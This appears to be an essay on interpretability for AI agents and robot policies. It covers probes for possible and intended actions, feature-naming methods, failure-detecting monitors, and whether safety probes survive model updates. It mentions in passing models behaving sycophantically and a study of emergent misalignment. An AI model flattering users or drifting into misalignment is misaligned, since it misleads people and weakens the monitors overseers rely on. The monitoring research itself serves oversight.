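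The two transcripts have the same tool list and the same words, so a classifier that counts words can do no better than chance. Switching the order of the two calls in half of the pairs would prevent a probe from relying on position. The customer wants the order to arrive, so cancelling it would be a bad choice in both transcripts, and a competent agent would not attempt it. A probe that succeeds is therefore probably not detecting the chosen action or the value of cancelling. Training the probe on some rules and testing it on others, such as refunds that require a returned parcel, would show whether the model has a general representation of unavailable actions.

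The experiment needs three versions of one model: the base model, a version trained with reward in the shop, and a version fine-tuned to imitate transcripts of the reward-trained model's attempts. The transcripts should include failed attempts, because otherwise only the reward-trained version would have seen the error that follows an attempt to cancel a labelled order.

| Which versions the probe succeeds on | Likely explanation |
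|---|---|
| All three, about equally | Pretraining was enough |
| Both trained versions, but not the base model | Experience with the tools |
| Only the reward-trained version | Reward, or acting for itself |
| None | The model works out what is possible only when it considers an action |

A second condition would omit the rule about labels from the prompt while the runtime still enforces it. The base model should then score at chance, and a higher score would mean that the transcripts contain other clues to the answer. If the reward-trained version still distinguished the matched transcripts, it would have learned part of the runtime's logic, as the Cartesian-cut essay predicts.

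Researchers could use the same recordings to test whether the activations are organized by which actions are available, by comparing matched situations as described earlier. They could also copy activations from a transcript where order A can't be cancelled into one where it can. If those activations represent whether the order can be cancelled, the agent should stop attempting a cancellation that the customer has asked for, but answer questions about delivery as before.

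## What does this change for interpretability?

If the agent in the simulated shop represented which orders it can still cancel, a researcher who probed only for customers, parcels and prices would miss this, because those labels don't depend on what the agent can do. A researcher who found the right activations would still need to work out what they represent, check that the agent uses them, and check again after further training.

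### Labels for actions as well as objects

Imagine a household agent looking for a cup. In each of these situations there is a drawer in front of it.

| Situation | Is there a drawer? | Can the agent open it? | Will the agent try? | Result of trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drawer works and holds the cup | Yes | Yes | Yes | Finds the cup |
| The drawer works, but the agent expects the cup elsewhere | Yes | Yes | No | Finds nothing |
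| The drawer is jammed, and the agent ignores a warning about it | Yes | No | Yes | Drawer stays shut |
| The drawer is jammed, and the agent heeds the warning | Yes | No | No | Drawer stays shut |

A probe for drawers gives the same result in all four situations, but a probe for possible actions and another for intended actions can together distinguish them. The most useful situation to detect is the third, where the first of these two probes shows that the drawer won't open and the second shows that the agent is about to pull the handle, because the agent has the information it needs and isn't acting on it. A probe for expected outcomes adds further information, since opening two working drawers can have different results.

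Poorly chosen labels can make a representation hard to find, as happened with the linear probes for black and white discs in Othello. Labels for possible actions take more work to collect than labels for objects, because a recording shows only the actions the agent took. But in a simulator, researchers can restore a saved state and try each action in turn.

### Describing a feature by its effects

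A sparse autoencoder produces thousands of features without names. The usual way to name one is to collect the texts that activate it most and ask a language model what they have in common. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares this with two methods based on the feature's effect on the model's output. One multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to score possible next tokens, then lists the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. The other amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most.

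They tested the descriptions in two ways. For the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. For the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model being studied wrote text, then did the same with two random features. They asked a judge which of the three sets of text fit the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

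For one group of features in Gemma 2 2B, descriptions based on activating texts passed the output test 49.2% of the time, while those from the two output-based methods passed 54.9% and 56.5% of the time. Descriptions based on activating texts did better on the input test. Combining the methods usually gave the best results on both tests.

A description of what activates a feature can differ a lot from a description of how the feature affects the output. One feature was active mainly on sentences about business and competition, but amplifying it produced words about war. It seems to contribute to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither description would reveal alone. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two descriptions for each of 100 features by hand, they found that only 41% of the pairs were similar.

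Output-based descriptions also helped find prompts that activate "dead" features, which no text in a reference collection activates. Prompts built from these descriptions activated 62% of the dead features in one group and 9% in another. A feature for a rare obstacle, such as a missing permission, could easily look dead if the reference texts never mention that obstacle.

For an agent, describing features by their effects on the output should help to separate a feature for doors from a feature for opening them. But this method favours features for actions the agent chooses over features for actions it could take. Amplifying a feature that represents "this door can open" might do nothing on random prompts, so researchers would need prompts with different goals, as in the earlier patching test. They would also need to distinguish the tokens a feature promotes from those it suppresses, because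 a feature that rules out an action is very different from one that permits it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not make this distinction.

### Naming robot features by events

Most robot policies output motor commands, so their features can't be interpreted through an output vocabulary. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used events in recorded runs instead. Their program finds the few moments that best summarize the path of the robot's gripper. It groups these moments by camera image, robot state and progress through the task, and keeps the groups that recur in at least half of the runs. It then scores features highly if their activity spikes, rises or falls at those moments, such as when the gripper closes on a bowl.

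To test the ranking, the researchers set high-scoring features to zero, one at a time, and let the robot attempt its tasks in simulation. The table compares the average success rates with those for two other ways of choosing features.

| Part of the policy | No edit | Chosen by events | Chosen by average activity | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
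| π0.5, vision-language part, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5, action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

Events helped find the features that matter in OpenVLA. In π0.5's action expert, removing almost any highly active feature stopped the robot from working, so we learn little from this result about what each feature means. Even in OpenVLA, removing features chosen for one task reduced success on other tasks by about as much as on that task, which suggests that the features correspond to movements many tasks share.

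The same study shows that a dictionary can reproduce nearly all the variance in a model's activations and still lose information the model needs. At OpenVLA's layer 16, the dictionary reproduced 99.9% of the variance, but when the researchers replaced the activations with this reproduction, the model's success rate fell from 68% to zero. The same replacement did little harm to π0.5. Jin and colleagues suggest that small errors push OpenVLA's commands into the wrong bins, and that the mistakes build up over a run. Information about affordances could likewise be in the small part of the activations that a dictionary leaves out, so researchers should test how the model behaves with the reproduced activations as well as measure the variance.

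The method detects events only from the gripper's movement, so it records nothing if an object slips or the robot switches targets without changing its path. It also records nothing for actions the robot could have taken but didn't. Events can therefore be used to name chosen actions and some of their results, but naming affordances requires labels from another source.

Many affordances also depend on continuous quantities, such as how far away a cup is. An ordinary sparse autoencoder may split one quantity over many features, each covering part of its range. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) uses features with three directions each, so that one feature can cover the whole range. In an early layer, redirecting a robot's reach from one object to another took an average of 2.15 of these features, compared with 3.50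 ordinary ones. But each three-direction feature contains three numbers, so the edit wasn't really smaller. For edits to the visual input, the ordinary features reproduced more of the intended effect, 97.3% compared with 84.6%.

### Detecting failures from named features

When a gripper closes short of a bowl, the error may lie in the policy's estimate of where the bowl was or in a decision to close too early. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, tried to distinguish such cases with two sets of labels. State labels describe the situation, such as "gripper near the bowl", and decision labels describe what the policy is about to do, such as "gripper closing next". A feature kept its label only if the label was true at least 90% of the time the feature was active in new runs. On OpenVLA, some state labels and some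 decision labels passed this test. None passed when the researchers tested individual neurons or an untrained copy of the policy.

They then trained a monitor on how often and how recently each named feature had been active. On π0.5 in simulation, it did about as well as a monitor that used the full activations (AUROC 0.991 versus 0.988). It caught 99% of failures, compared with 95% for the full-activation monitor, raised false alarms in 3% of successful runs versus 6%, and typically responded 10 steps after the failure began versus 25. On OpenVLA, the two monitors were about equally accurate.

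Results on a real robot were much weaker. The main monitor's AUROC was 0.70 on a pot-and-stove task and 0.60 on a cup task, and neither figure was clearly better than chance. The operator had ended failed attempts about two seconds after they went wrong, which left little to detect. The best variant still detected 8 of 11 failures on the stove task, with one false alarm.

Explaining failures was harder than detecting them. A language model that read the record of active features identified the type of failure correctly in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases, about as often as a fixed rule did. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to gaps in their list of labels. A useful addition would be a label for whether a grasp would succeed from the current position. "Gripper near the bowl" is only a rough substitute, because a nearby bowl may be tilted or out of line with the gripper.

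### Does the agent use what a probe reads?

In Liang and colleagues' audit of engineering sketches, probes identified geometric relations far better than the models did. The models only had to choose among eight answers, but some failures were extreme. Mistral-7B answered "coincident" 99.8% of the time.

The models did poorly partly because they favoured certain answers whatever the sketch showed. Correcting for this raised their F1 scores to between 0.142 and 0.380, still far below the probes' scores. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-3B's score only from 0.089 to 0.138.

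Liang and colleagues then intervened on three of the models. They added noise to the input for one part of a sketch, then restored that part's original activations at layer 4. When the noise had changed the probe's prediction, restoring the activations brought back the original prediction 75% to 84% of the time. But the experiment measured the probe's output, so it doesn't show that the model's own answer depends on these activations. When the researchers pushed the activations from "no constraint" towards "parallel", the model's answer changed to "parallel" at most 7% of the time, which was not consistently better than pushing in random directions.

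Fine-tuning on 400 examples raised the three models' scores to between 0.637 and 0.699. Classifiers trained on the same number of examples but given only the numbers in the sketch reached at most 0.484. The pretrained activations were therefore useful for the task, even though the models had made little use of them before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may have changed the representation, so the result doesn't prove that the models only had to learn to output what they already encoded.

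How much this matters for a monitor depends on its purpose. If a shop wants to know whether an order can still be cancelled, an accurate probe may be enough. If it wants to know whether the agent will try to cancel the order, the probe has to read something that influences the agent's decision or reliably correlates with it. Further training or an unusual request could break a mere correlation, and the probe's score on the original test data would not show this.

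Such a monitor therefore needs an intervention test like the one described earlier. Ahmed and colleagues ran one by holding named features at a high value while the robot moved. In OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92% for 12 of 14 kinds of movement.

In the same test on π0.5, amplifying the feature that accompanied movement in one direction reduced that movement from 36% of steps to 6%. Amplifying random features instead resulted in 48%. The feature predicted the movement well, but amplifying it had the opposite effect, so an operator who relied on its name to correct the robot would have made the error worse. An edit that has no effect is harder to interpret, because the network may keep a second copy of the information that the edit didn't touch.

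### Success and failure at each step

An agent can take several sensible steps before it makes the mistake that ruins a task, so a label for the whole run does not show where it went wrong. *From Actions to Understanding* (Kaur, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a household agent that had to put a roll of paper next to a toilet. It searched the shelves, then tried to use a drawer that did not exist.

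The researchers labelled each step by letting the agent continue from it several times and averaging the final rewards. They called a step successful or failing if its average was typical of only one group, and they limited each kind of labelling error to 10%. They then trained a separate linear probe for each step and layer of Llama-2-7B, which had learned the tasks by imitating experts. Because each probe covered only one step number, it could not succeed just by tracking how long the run had lasted.

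| Environment | Probe accuracy across steps and layers |
|---|---|
| ScienceWorld, familiar kinds of task | 83% to 100% |
| ScienceWorld, new kinds of task | 50% to 100% |
| ALFWorld | 60% to 95% |

These figures are probably imprecise. Every ALFWorld accuracy is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that each test used as few as 20 examples. The study also doesn't compare the probes with a classifier that reads only the text of the run, where an error message might reveal that the agent is in trouble.

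The labels measure value, meaning how well this agent is likely to do from the current step. A step counts as failing if the agent usually fails from there, even if the task is still possible. A falling score would have shown that the household agent was in trouble, but not that the cause was a missing drawer. A probe for possible actions at the same step might have revealed the cause. Knowing that a run is failing also doesn't make it easy to fix. Adding a "success" direction to the activations at step 3 improved performance by only 1.1%, compared with 2.8% to 6.8% for three more resource-intensive methods.

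### Do old probes work after new training?

Training a probe takes labelled data, so developers would like to keep using the same probe when the model changes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two language models, updated the models in 12 ways, and tested the old probes on the updated models. Compressing the weights lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of cases, while fine-tuning through small added sets of weights did so in 43% to 54% of cases. How well a probe kept working also depended heavily on what it detected.

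| What the probe detects | AUROC before updates | Median change | Cases with a drop of 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% |
| Unsafe requests, as opposed to safe ones that sound similar | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% |

Newly trained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the information had usually moved rather than disappeared. New labels weren't always necessary. Duan ran the old and new models on the same unlabelled prompts and fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones. In a separate test, this repaired all 111 cases that needed it.

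*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) found much less damage. Training four base models to imitate a stronger reasoning model, or to follow instructions, rotated the direction between safe and unsafe prompts by 17° to 35°, but the old probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. A rotation can leave a probe's scores unchanged if the activations move at right angles to the probe's direction. The two studies also conflict less than they seem to, because Tsatsos's prompts came from XSTest, which Duan also used for the most stable probe in the table.

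A probe's AUROC can stay stable while its false alarms increase, because AUROC doesn't depend on the alarm threshold. On a second set of prompts, the original probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. The same probes flagged 38% to 68% of them on the models that had imitated the reasoning model.

Neither study tested agentic training. The closest hint about which probes would still work after it comes from moving probes between different models. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) aligned pairs of models using 600 unlabelled sentences. On three tasks whose labels depended only on the prompt, simple probes kept 94% to 99.5% of their advantage over chance. Probes for sycophancy, where the label was whether the model changed its answer to agree with the user, fell from an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.62 with one method and from 0.78 to 0.71 with another.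 Much of the drop occurred because the models were sycophantic on different prompts, so a probe trained to predict one model's behaviour did not match the other model's labels.

Agentic training changes what a model does, so probes for intended actions should go out of date sooner than probes for possible actions. Whether a drawer is jammed, for example, doesn't depend on the model's policy. But some affordances do change with training. Once a model learns long multiplication, it no longer needs a calculator for it, so a probe for whether the model needs one would have outdated labels.

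Dictionaries trained on one version of a model can have similar problems on later versions. Researchers already reuse them this way. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), for example, applies a dictionary trained on the GPT-4o base model to later versions of the model. Tsatsos summarizes earlier tests in which a dictionary from the Mistral-7B base model worked almost as well on the chat model as one trained on the chat model itself, but a dictionary for a small Gemma model transferred poorly. Refitting a dictionary can restore its accuracy, but the old names for its features may no longer apply. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) points out that refitting doesn't guarantee that individual features keep their organization.

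### Are the existing tools enough?

Reward training may change too little for any of this to matter. Most features survived it in the crosscoder comparison described earlier. Tsatsos found even less change in a preliminary test of reward-trained models, where the cosine similarity between activations before and after training was at least 0.9998. This corresponds to an angle of at most about 1°, compared with 16° to 38° for models trained to imitate a reasoning model.

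Old probes would probably work on those reward-trained models, and it makes sense to try them before training new ones. But Tsatsos left these models out of the main study because they had changed too little to test whether a probe still works after a model changes. Results from these models can't show what happens after long training on tools, which may alter an agent's behaviour much more. A small overall change can also be important. When Jin and colleagues removed OpenVLA's top five features one at a time, three of them accounted for nearly all of the lost success. A change in three features out of thousands would barely affect an average over all the activations.

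The objection also leaves open whether tools that remain accurate measure the right things. After reward training, a probe may still detect drawers perfectly but produce the same output for a working drawer and a jammed one.

A developer can check for both problems by keeping a fixed set of situations labeled with possible actions, intended actions and outcomes. After each stage of training, they update the labels that depend on the agent, then test the old probes and newly trained ones on the set. If only the new probes work, the information has probably moved, and realigning the activations may be enough. If neither works, the information is gone or a linear probe can no longer read it. If both work, the developer still has to repeat the intervention test, because training may have changed how the agent uses the information without changing where it is.
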